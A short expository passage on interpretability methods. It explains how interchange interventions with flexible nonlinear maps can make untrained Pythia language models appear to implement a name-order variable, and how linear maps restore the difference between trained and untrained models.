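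Some causal methods do give results for untrained networks, and these can be misleading. In an interchange intervention, the researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable and runs the network on two inputs. The researcher then copies the part of the state thought to hold that variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied this method to sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the key to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed variable was the order of the names. To find where the network holds it, they trained a map from the network's states to new coordinates.

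With a flexible nonlinear map, the outputs of untrained Pythia language models changed as predicted 100 per cent of the time, although the models could not do the task. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before. With a linear map, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. The flexible map had evidently learned to produce the required outputs itself, much as a large probe can learn a task from its labels. Restricting the map to linear functions restores a difference between trained and untrained networks, but requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly.
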